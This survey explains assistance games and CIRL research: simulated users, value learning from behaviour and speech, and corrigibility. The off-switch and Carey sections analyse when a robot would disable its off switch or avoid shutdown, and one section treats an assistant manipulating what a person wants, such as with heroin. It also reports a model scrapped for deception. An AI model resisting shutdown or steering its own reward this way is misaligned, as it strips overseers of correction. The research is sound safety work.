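These results come from experiments with a simulated person, and an assistant trained with a poor simulation may not help a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They used the recordings to build or test eight models of the person.

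Two models learned to build efficiently by reinforcement learning, one with an entropy bonus that made it choose actions roughly by a softmax rule. Both predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. After ten minutes alone, real players had completed 80% of the house, while these models had completed at least 99%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of these models had completed only 41%.

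The most useful models combined the two approaches with piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but favours those a person would probably take. The version trained on all 18 sessions completed 75% in ten minutes. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best when paired with the other simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues used this version to train the assistant for real players.

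### A test with real players

Sixteen people each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained by imitation, in varying orders. The imitation assistant learned first from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from recordings of the human helper. This resembles how chatbots are trained before developers use people's ratings of their answers.

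The players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the others itself.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained on a simulated person can help real people, though the sample is small. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are a better way to train assistants in general. The imitation assistant learned from only nine recordings of human help, whereas chatbots learn from far more. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge on its own.

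### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and written descriptions of tasks would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be to write code that passes a set of tests. Tests that the user can't see would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice.

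Requests made in conversation are often incomplete at first. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and later rules out dairy. They replace the assistance game's single fixed goal with a set of goals that can grow or shrink. A language model proposes possible sets in words, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones.

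Ma and colleagues don't claim this is optimal, and one of their tests shows that it doesn't help much when the right goal is missing from the list of possible goals. On 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing pairs always found the right goal if it was on the list, while asking a model directly found it about 60% of the time. When the model had to list the possible goals itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for the other methods.

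Planning is also harder in conversation, because existing algorithms for assistance games can't search over every possible sentence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, REVOIR, that looks only one step ahead. It keeps a few guesses about what the user wants, predicts how the user would answer a question, and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

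For example, suppose the assistant is 70% sure what someone means. The right action is worth 1 point, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking the user a question lowers the score by 0.1. Acting now is worth 0.7 points on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong action, also at a loss of 0.1 points, acting now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should act without asking.

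In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR needed no training. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR only with simulated users and say that testing it with real users is an important next step.

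Other researchers do train the assistant, using much of the approach Laidlaw and colleagues outlined. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on simulated conversations in which the judge can see the user's goal but the assistant can't. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes simulated users who leave out parts of their request, and tests the trained assistants with real people, measuring both the quality of the work and the burden on the user. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), by contrast, a model that can see the simulated user's beliefs and goals writes replies, and the assistant learns to produce similar ones without seeing those beliefs and goals.

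All three methods need a convincing simulated user, which is harder to build than a simulated Minecraft player. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that telling an existing chatbot to play the user works poorly. The researchers instead trained a model on what users had written in a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Assistants performed worse when they talked to this more realistic user.

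## What the game assumes about the person

A more realistic simulated user gives the assistant a better model of the person, but several assumptions about her are part of the game itself. She knows θ, the parameter that describes what she wants, and θ never changes. The assistant's prior gives the true θ a nonzero probability. She plays the strategy the assistant expects, and she is the only person it serves. Any of these assumptions can fail with real people, and some failures do much more damage than others.

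### When she doesn't know what she wants

A person may not know θ because she has too little experience. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study someone who repeatedly picks from a row of slot machines. She learns what each machine pays by playing it, while the robot sees only which one she picks. They find that a person who plays better alone doesn't always do better with the robot's help. For example, someone who switches machines whenever one fails to pay may win less alone than a more patient player, but the robot can infer what each play paid from whether she switches.

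In that game, one machine is best for her, and she can find out which. Armstrong argues that a person's values are often less settled than this. On his account, she has partial models of the world, with clear preferences within each. The models are simplified, can conflict, and work well only in familiar situations. Her overall values come from some process of combining these models, which may not happen until someone asks what she values.

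Suppose an assistant asks a woman what she really wants, and she answers "money" and confirms it when asked if she is sure. An assistant that assumes she knows θ has little reason to ask again, so it tries to make her rich. On Armstrong's account, it should ask about cases where she would have money without the things she associates with it, such as having a fortune when she can't buy anything and everyone despises her. She may never have considered this before, so her answer is partly a new decision. Another assistant that asked different questions might arrive at a different θ, and the game has no rule for choosing between them.

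Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, concluded that an assistant would need to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well. In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, feared that philosophy would be among the last activities to benefit from AI, because it is hard even to recognise a correct answer. As Christiano understood Russell's view from a conversation, people also have preferences about how to think through moral questions, so an assistant could learn which ways of deliberating they endorse and then deliberate that way. The person then doesn't have to know what she values, but she does need fairly settled views on how to find out.

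### Whether an assistant can steer what it learns

In the article, Armstrong also worried that an assistant able to predict and manipulate people could make someone confirm that she wants whatever is easiest to provide. For instance, it might give her heroin and then ask whether she wants heroin.

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, replied that CIRL treats θ as a historical fact, which the assistant can discover but not change. In Taylor's example, the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 points to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't. The assistant expects her to report her tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has taken heroin. Giving her heroin is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 point on average, and her answer would be no more informative afterwards, so the assistant has no reason to do it.

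A Bayesian assistant can't expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction. Here it expects her to say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A yes would raise its belief that she likes heroin to 73%, and a no would lower it to 14%. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average to the 40% it started with.

This assistant is still wrong about heroin. If it gave her some for another reason and she asked for more, it would become more confident that she had liked heroin all along. But it doesn't foresee this, so it has no reason to bring it about. Christiano said he couldn't construct any Bayesian assistant that would manipulate people in this way. To get one that did, a designer would have to write the updating rule directly, such as "whatever she says is true", or make her preferences depend on what the assistant does.

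Armstrong answered that an assistant could correctly predict the effect of heroin and still assume that she always chooses rationally. It would then conclude that she likes heroin if she has been forced to take it, and that this was always part of her reward function. Because its model of how she chooses is wrong, it may give her the heroin even though it isn't steering its beliefs, since θ is fixed.

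Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made the disagreement precise. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her reward function. Becoming a banker would earn her 10 points and becoming a doctor only 1. Whether she can manipulate the result depends on what she believes about her parents.

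| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Nothing, because she gets the same answer from either | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | It decides her career | Riggable |

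In the riggable case, the child will accept a loss under both reward functions. If asking her mother lost her 5 points whatever her career, she would still ask, because 10 − 5 is more than 1.

Letting a program influence its reward function can do harm even when the odds of each possible function stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to earning the point if the other side wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so its expected reward function doesn't change. It will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

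A belief that stays constant on average is therefore not enough to rule out manipulation. The reward function must depend only on facts the assistant can't affect, which Armstrong and colleagues show makes manipulation impossible. The assistance game meets this condition because θ is drawn at random before anyone acts. So the Bayesian reply is right about the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, but it doesn't protect the users of a system that treats their approval as the goal itself. It also doesn't settle what to do when people's wants really change. Someone who takes heroin may come to want it, and the game has no rule for deciding whether her earlier or later wants count.

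### Teaching an assistant that doesn't expect it

The assistant also has to guess whether the person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong guess is worse. They compare an assistant that expects the person just to do the task, as in plain IRL, with one that expects the person to teach. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the first assistant paired with a teacher does at least as well as the second paired with someone who isn't teaching.

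The proof starts with a person who does the task without teaching and an assistant that gives its best response to her behaviour. If she starts teaching this assistant, the result cannot get worse, because teaching here means changing her behaviour in a way that helps. If the assistant instead starts to expect teaching but she doesn't teach, the result cannot improve, because the assistant was already giving its best response.

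The block-stacking game described earlier illustrates this. If the assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability of 1/4, and this matches how often people want it, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | She simply builds | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant expects her simply to build | 75% | 75% |
| The assistant expects her to teach | 62.5% | 100% |

The assistant in the first row always builds the tall shape, which is right three times in four. The assistant in the second row is wrong when a person who isn't teaching wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side.

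Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, each either safe or worth −2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group just tried to score points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their demonstration, and that they would earn the learner's points as a bonus. People in this group tended to visit several safe colours and walk over them repeatedly.

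As the proof predicts, the assistant that expected teaching did significantly worse with the first group than the plain assistant did with the second. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the plain assistant with the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The plain model better described 89.7% of the people who simply played for points, but the teaching model better described only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the assistant that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the plain assistant hardly changed. They acknowledge that inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the assistant that expected teaching would still have been ahead. Real teachers must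 also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

Giving the assistant a mixture of the two models didn't make its inferences more accurate either, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better. Milli and Dragan use a made-up set of nine observations to show how this can happen. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but the other leads to more accurate inferences about what each person wanted.

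Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that an assistant that expects a person to teach it gives her more control, even when its model of her is wrong. In the block game, someone who learns how this assistant interprets her actions can raise her success rate from 62.5% to 100%. This design therefore seems better suited to a tool that people use every day than to one they use once.

Even an experienced user would still need to know the assistant's prior, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers such shared knowledge unlikely in real applications.

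### More than one person

Most assistants will affect many people, who want different things. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says this is far from impossible to handle and gives the example of a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities.

Adding utilities requires a common scale, which someone has to choose because behaviour doesn't provide one. Suppose turning up the heating is worth 3 points to one flatmate and −2 to another. The sum is 1, so the assistant turns it up. But doubling the second flatmate's rewards and halving her β would fit her behaviour equally well, as explained earlier, and the sum would become −1. The flatmates also have a reason to mislead the assistant, since each can get her way by acting as if she cares more than she does. A single person who shares the assistant's reward has no such reason.

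### Letting someone press the off switch

Including the truth in the prior matters most when the person is trying to stop the assistant. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a very small assistance game. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch.

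Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −8 to the person, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, it gains 10 points half the time and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The robot lets her use the switch because her decision depends on something it doesn't know. If she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to wait.

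Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10(1-e) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8e = 5 - 9e$$

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 4/9, so she only has to be a little better than a coin toss. But a more confident robot needs a more reliable person. If *p* is the probability it gives to the bad outcome, waiting beats acting at once when

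$$8p(1-e) > 10(1-p)e$$

If she errs one time in ten, the robot waits only if *p* is above about 12%. If she errs one time in a hundred, 1.2% is enough. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

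$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\dot\pi\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the probability that she allows the action rises with its value to her, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on the action's value to her.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't choose good plans to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers also acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable its off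 switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

If the prior gives the bad outcome zero probability, the robot expects 10 points from acting and 10(1 − *e*) from waiting. Any chance that she will make a mistake is then a reason to bypass her. Seeing her reach for the switch doesn't raise the probability of the bad outcome, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, which is zero, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake. A very small prior probability has nearly the same effect. If it is 1% and she errs one time in ten, her decision to press the switch raises the probability of the bad outcome to only 8%, and the robot still expects 8.5 points from acting.

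### A plus sign instead of a minus

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the theorems about deferring assume the designers have made no mistakes, but people need an off switch precisely when the designers have made one. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action, but there is a 10% chance that the robot's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus.

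The faulty robot expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54 points, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about θ. This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 points on average. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average total is −1.05. Letting the person recommend a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to earn more by carrying on.

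Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order helps, because the person can always recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the point where she could shut it down, it will. A large reward for shutting down would make the working robot shut down too. The designer could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the button loses the robot even a little reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

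One possible reply is that the robot could test its own model. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that it follow every order for a trial period while checking how well it predicts them. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey answers that a programming error can also spoil the test. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. It will believe it predicted the person's orders perfectly, and after the trial it will start doing harm.

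*Human Control* (2023) gives a more exact answer about when CIRL works. It proves that the assistant will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to, provided that four conditions hold:

- it can work out what she wants from its observations
- it is able to shut itself down
- she never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed
- it knows what she has observed

This proof doesn't cover Carey's case, because a robot with the wrong sign in its formula can't work out what the person wants. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The robot would also have a slight reason to keep the module. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

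Of the five assumptions, the one about the prior determines whether an assistant remains correctable. A designer who knows that people change their minds, teach badly or disagree can add these possibilities to the model, so that the assistant can learn about them from behaviour. But if the prior excludes the truth, the person's corrections can't lead the assistant to it. Carey points out that reasoning about every possible world and set of values would take far too much computation, so designers have to leave things out. Values that people construct when asked are especially hard to include, because a prior over fixed values of θ can't contain an answer that doesn't exist yet.

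### Russell's view in October 2026

Russell no longer likes to describe the goal as alignment. The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell responded, "I think it's about time."

A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his argument. Russell started using the term in 2014 and now regrets it. He says people assume the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with us and know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a job that someone can finish before leaving the system to run on its own.

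Stuart Russell mainly criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a goal and the machine pursues it. This worked in laboratories, where a robot might only drive to the lift or greet a visitor and people could foresee most of the consequences. It fails when a machine can do much more and acts in the outside world.

This fits the idea behind assistance games. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell proposed machines that are unsure what people prefer and whose only goal is to learn and satisfy those preferences. Such a machine doesn't need to know exactly what anyone wants, as long as people can still correct it.

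In the 2026 interview, Russell also called for mandatory state certification of AI models before release, and criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow development instead. He compared AI models to passenger aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they pass long trials and receive a safety certificate. Outside testers might notice that a robot ignores its off switch even when its own reasoning finds nothing wrong, but only if they test it in a situation where the fault affects its behaviour.

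## Why statements do not fit into the inference

People could greatly reduce a machine's uncertainty about what they want by telling it. IRL has no obvious way to use these statements, because the observer infers a reward function from observed state-action pairs. Suppose a woman with no savings says to a friend over dinner, "If I were rich I would give half away." The state is the dinner, and the action is speaking. Her sentence describes a pair nobody has observed, in which she is rich and gives half her money to charity.

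The observer can't infer much from her other behaviour. She gives almost nothing to charity now, but someone with no savings might do the same however generous she was. Suppose he initially thinks it equally likely that she would give half away or keep it all. His belief after dinner depends on how he treats the sentence.

### Four ways to treat a sentence

He can ignore the sentence, as most of the methods described so far do. The Google Maps team, for example, recorded which roads drivers took but not what they said about them. Ignoring the sentence can't mislead him, but it leaves his belief at 50% and discards evidence about a situation nobody has seen her in, where inferences from behaviour are least reliable.

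He can instead count the remark as one more action at the dinner. Speaking costs her nothing and changes nothing that follows, so every sentence she could say has the same value, *q*. If there are *n* possible sentences, softmax choice gives the one she said, *u*, a probability of

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta q}}{n\, e^{\beta q}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose a woman says what she would do with a fortune, and an observer starts with a 50% belief that she would do it. If the statement has no consequences in his model, she is equally likely to make it under every reward function, so his belief stays at 50% however often she repeats it. He learns something only if the model gives the statement a consequence, such as impressing her friend. He then learns that she likes to impress her friend, but still doesn't learn what she would do with a fortune.

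A third option is to add the state and action she described to the record, as if he had seen her rich and giving half away. Suppose giving half is worth 2 points more than keeping everything if she is generous, and 2 points less if she isn't. With β = 1, softmax choice gives the donation a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so his belief that she is generous rises to 88%. It would have risen just as much if she had actually given away half a fortune. If she makes the remark at three dinners, his belief reaches 99.8%. He also has to invent the details of the state, since she didn't say how rich she would be or whether she would have children to provide for.

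Finally, he can use a separate error model for speech. Suppose 90% of people who would give half say they would, and 60% of people who wouldn't also say they would, because it sounds good. His belief then rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

| How the observer treats the sentence | His belief that she would give half |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Counts it as a costless action | 50% |
| Counts it as an observed donation | 88% |
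| Uses a separate model of error for speech | 60% |

The error model is the most sensible of these, but someone has to supply its two percentages. If both were 90%, the observer would learn nothing from the sentence. If people who boast about their generosity were less generous than average, the sentence would be evidence against her generosity. The observer can't settle this from her own record unless she becomes rich, and so has to rely on comparing what other people say with what they do.

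*Normative assumptions*, an essay on how to infer values from what people say, points out that training a program to recognise insincere statements is circular. Someone has to label the training examples as true or false, and the labels are themselves statements by people who may be biased or lying. Using one group to speak and another to label only means judging the first group's biases by the second's.

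### What a sentence means in an assistance game

Unlike plain IRL, an assistance game gives people a reason to speak. Suppose an assistant is drafting the woman's will, including what should happen if she comes into money. Both get 1 point if the will does what she wants and 0 if it doesn't. Speaking itself still doesn't change her score, but what she says now affects what the assistant writes. The sentences she could say therefore no longer have the same value to her, and she has a reason to choose the one that leads to the right will.

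The assistant's interpretation determines which sentence that is. Suppose she can say either "give half away" or "keep it all", and the assistant initially thinks she is equally likely to want either. The table gives the average points.

| | The assistant takes her literally | The assistant reverses what she says | The assistant ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says what she wants | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
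| She says the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| She speaks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in Hadfield-Menell's lava example, two opposite codes work equally well. A speaker can say what she means to a listener who takes her literally, or say the opposite to a listener who reverses everything she says. Speaking at random to a listener who ignores her is also stable, because neither of them can do better by changing strategy alone.

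Economists have long known about this problem. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company and a new employee, Sally, who both want her to have a job that suits her ability. She can say whether her ability is high or low, but saying "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low would work equally well if the company understood. There is also always a stable outcome in which the company ignores whatever she says, which economists call a babbling equilibrium.

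Actions are less arbitrary than statements because they have effects even when nobody is watching. The algorithm of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can therefore start from what a person would do alone. This does not work for statements, because a person alone has no reason to prefer one statement to another. An assistant that starts from what she would say alone learns nothing from her words, so she has no reason to choose them carefully.

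The person and the assistant could develop a code through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that players without a common language must learn to communicate by watching each other over time. In their game the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn what "coffee" means by bringing some. It can't learn what "if I were rich" means this way, because no reward arrives until she is rich.

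Real people already have a language, and Farrell and Rabin consider the babbling equilibrium absurd for two people who share one. Listeners start from the usual meaning of a sentence, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But the rules of the game don't include that meaning, so a designer has to add it.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that two modest assumptions are enough to produce plain speech and a literal listener in a game like the one about the will. The first is that nobody uses words in reverse, which removes the middle row and middle column of the table. Saying what she wants is then never worse than any alternative, and is better if the assistant takes her literally. Taking her literally is likewise never worse, and is better if she says what she wants. The second assumption is that both players avoid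 strategies that can only do as well as another or worse, which leaves only plain speech and literal listening. Neither assumption is enough alone. With the reversed strategies still in the game, plain speech scores zero against a listener who reverses everything, so it isn't always the safer choice.

In practice, the designer builds the ordinary meaning of sentences into the assistant's model of the person. For example, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to estimate how likely someone with a given plan is to say a given sentence.

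### Sentences as choices

A more general framework comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat anything a person does or says as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. The observer has to specify two things. One is the choice set *C*, which contains everything she could have done or said instead. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into trajectories. It is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence. The probability that she chooses option *c*\* is then

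$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where ξ is a trajectory and *r* is its reward. For a demonstration, the choice set contains every trajectory she could have taken, and the grounding function leaves each one as it is. For an off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it translates into the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing translates into the robot carrying on. For language, the options are the sentences she might have used. Each translates into all the trajectories that fit it, usually with equal probability.

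In one of their examples, a person tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still obeys her, but if she had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so. Suppose she wants the robot either to reach the far side of a lake by land or to stand still. The outcome she wants is worth 2 points, and the other is worth 0. The table gives the average value of the trajectories that fit each sentence.

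| Sentence | If she wants it on the far side | If she wants it to stay put |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't go into the water" | 1 | 1 |
| "Stay where you are" | 0 | 2 |
| "Walk round the lake" | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot considers both goals equally likely and assumes that she chose between the first two sentences. "Don't go into the water" is worth 1 point either way, so on its own it doesn't favour either goal. But she passed up "Stay where you are", which would have been worth 2 points if she wanted the robot to stay. With β = 1, the robot's belief that she wants it on the far side rises to 73%. Jeon and colleagues point out that this reasoning is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer more than a sentence literally says.

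The inference depends heavily on which other sentences the robot thinks she considered. If all three were available to her, its belief should stay at 50%. If the only alternative was "Walk round the lake", the belief should fall to 27%, because she passed up the clearest way to send it there. A robot with the wrong list can conclude the opposite of what it should. Freedman and colleagues found the same problem with demonstrations. However, a grid has a limited number of routes, while nobody can list everything a person might have said.

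This version of the framework treats sentences as instructions to a robot, but the remark at dinner is not an instruction. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) extends the framework to speakers who aim partly to get the right action now and partly to describe what they want in general. To use the remark, the observer could translate it into trajectories in which she is rich and gives half away. If the only alternative was "I would keep it all", the formula gives a belief of 88%, the same as if he had watched her make the donation.

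Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of signal its own β, so he can assume that speech is less reliable than action. With β = 0.2 for speech, his belief that she would give half comes to 60%, the same as under the separate error model. If she instead says "I would keep it all", his belief falls to 20% under the error model, because 10% of people who would give half say this and 40% of those who wouldn't. Under softmax choice with β = 0.2, it falls only to 40%. A low β represents frequent errors but no bias towards statements that sound good, and without that bias an unflattering admission is no stronger evidence than a boast.

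### The smoker who says he wants to quit

Words and behaviour often point in different directions, and the observer then has to weigh one against the other. If each signal is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed, he can multiply their probabilities, as Jeon and colleagues propose. Suppose a man smokes every day and says he wants to quit. The observer starts with even odds on whether he values smoking, and uses these probabilities:

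| What the observer sees | If the man values smoking | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| He smokes today (model without addiction) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| He smokes today (model with addiction) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He says "I want to quit" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without addiction in the model, a day of smoking multiplies the odds that he values it by 18, since 0.9/0.05 is 18. A statement that he wants to quit divides them by 4. After one day and one statement, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that he values smoking. A second statement brings them down to 1.1 to 1, so a day of smoking slightly outweighs two statements. If he smokes every day for a week and says once a day that he wants to quit, the odds reach about 37,000 to 1 that he values it. He would have had to say it at least 15 times that week for the odds to favour his not valuing smoking.

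When the model includes addiction, he smokes 90% of the time whether he values it or not, so his smoking gives the observer no evidence about what he values. A single statement is then enough to make the observer 80% sure that he doesn't value smoking. The statement carries the same weight in both models, which differ only in how the observer explains the smoking.

The observer doesn't have to be sure that the man is addicted. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance of addiction, whether or not the man values smoking. Half of the men who don't value smoking would then smoke about as often as those who do, so no amount of smoking can raise the odds that the man values it above 2 to 1. One statement reverses those odds, leaving the observer 67% sure that the man doesn't value smoking. If the chance of addiction is only one in ten, the odds can't go above 10 to 1, and two independent statements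 outweigh any amount of smoking.

But his statements may not be independent. If he is only trying to please his doctor when he says he wants to quit, he will say it at every appointment, and the tenth time adds almost no evidence to the first. Treating the statements as independent would repeat the mistake in the model without addiction, which counts each day of smoking as a new decision when a single addiction could explain all of them.

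The observer can't determine which model to use from more data on his smoking, because a man who loves cigarettes and an addict who doesn't may smoke on exactly the same days. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, and adding speech doesn't remove it, because the figures 0.2 and 0.8 are assumptions about how what he wants affects what he says, just as the addiction is an assumption about how it affects what he does.

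### Predictions, preferences and wishes

"I want to quit" is also ambiguous. The man may be predicting that he will stop, expressing a preference for not smoking, or wishing that he didn't want cigarettes. The calculation above assumed the second meaning.

A smoker's prediction, such as "I'll probably have one after lunch", is about his policy. A reward function alone can't represent it, because what he does also depends on his planner. An addict who hates smoking can correctly make the same prediction. An observer who infers from it that he values smoking makes the same mistake as the model without addiction.

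A preference such as "I'd rather be healthy than smoke" fits a reward function well, because the function can give more points to being healthy. It can also give points to situations a person has never been in, so the woman's remark at dinner can fit too, if she means that she would prefer giving half away to keeping it all. But she phrased it as a prediction, so she may instead be forecasting what she would do, perhaps wrongly, or wishing she were the kind of person who would do it.

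A wish such as "I wish I didn't want cigarettes" is harder to represent, because a reward function scores states and actions but not itself. The observer can work around this by making the craving part of the state and giving more reward to states without it. Joining a clinic then has value to the man even on days when he also wants to smoke. But this treats the craving as something that happens to him and not as part of what he wants, and the observer has to choose whether to treat it that way before the inference begins.

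People have wishes about their own desires, so the preferences they act on can differ from the ones they endorse, meaning those they would stand by after thinking about them. The smoker acts on a preference for cigarettes and may endorse a preference for being without them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal ones, which are what people would want if they were rational and well informed. Li attributes differences between the two partly to limited options and false beliefs, which can also mislead IRL. Li adds that people may give up one thing they value for another, or may have adapted their preferences to a life with few options.

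A sceptic can reply that the smoker's only preference is to smoke and that he has a mistaken belief about himself. His behaviour can't disprove this, and neither can his words, since people can be mistaken about what they want. *Normative assumptions* suggests that people settle such cases by judging which influences on a choice ought to matter. Someone who offers more for an item after hearing a random high number seems biased. If he offers more because the seller complimented him, the bias is less clear. If the whole exchange is broadcast to the world, paying more after a compliment seems reasonable. The behaviour is much the same in each case, but people count only some of the influences as part of what he cares about. They disagree about many others, possibly including cravings.

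### Why behaviour may still be better evidence

Economists have good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. People can say things without acting on them, and what they say often flatters them. If the smoker has an 80% chance of telling his doctor he wants to quit, whether or not he values smoking, then his saying so is no evidence of whether he values it. Farrell and Rabin show how this happens in a second version of the story about Sally, in which the demanding job now pays better, so she wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so the company should ignore her claim.

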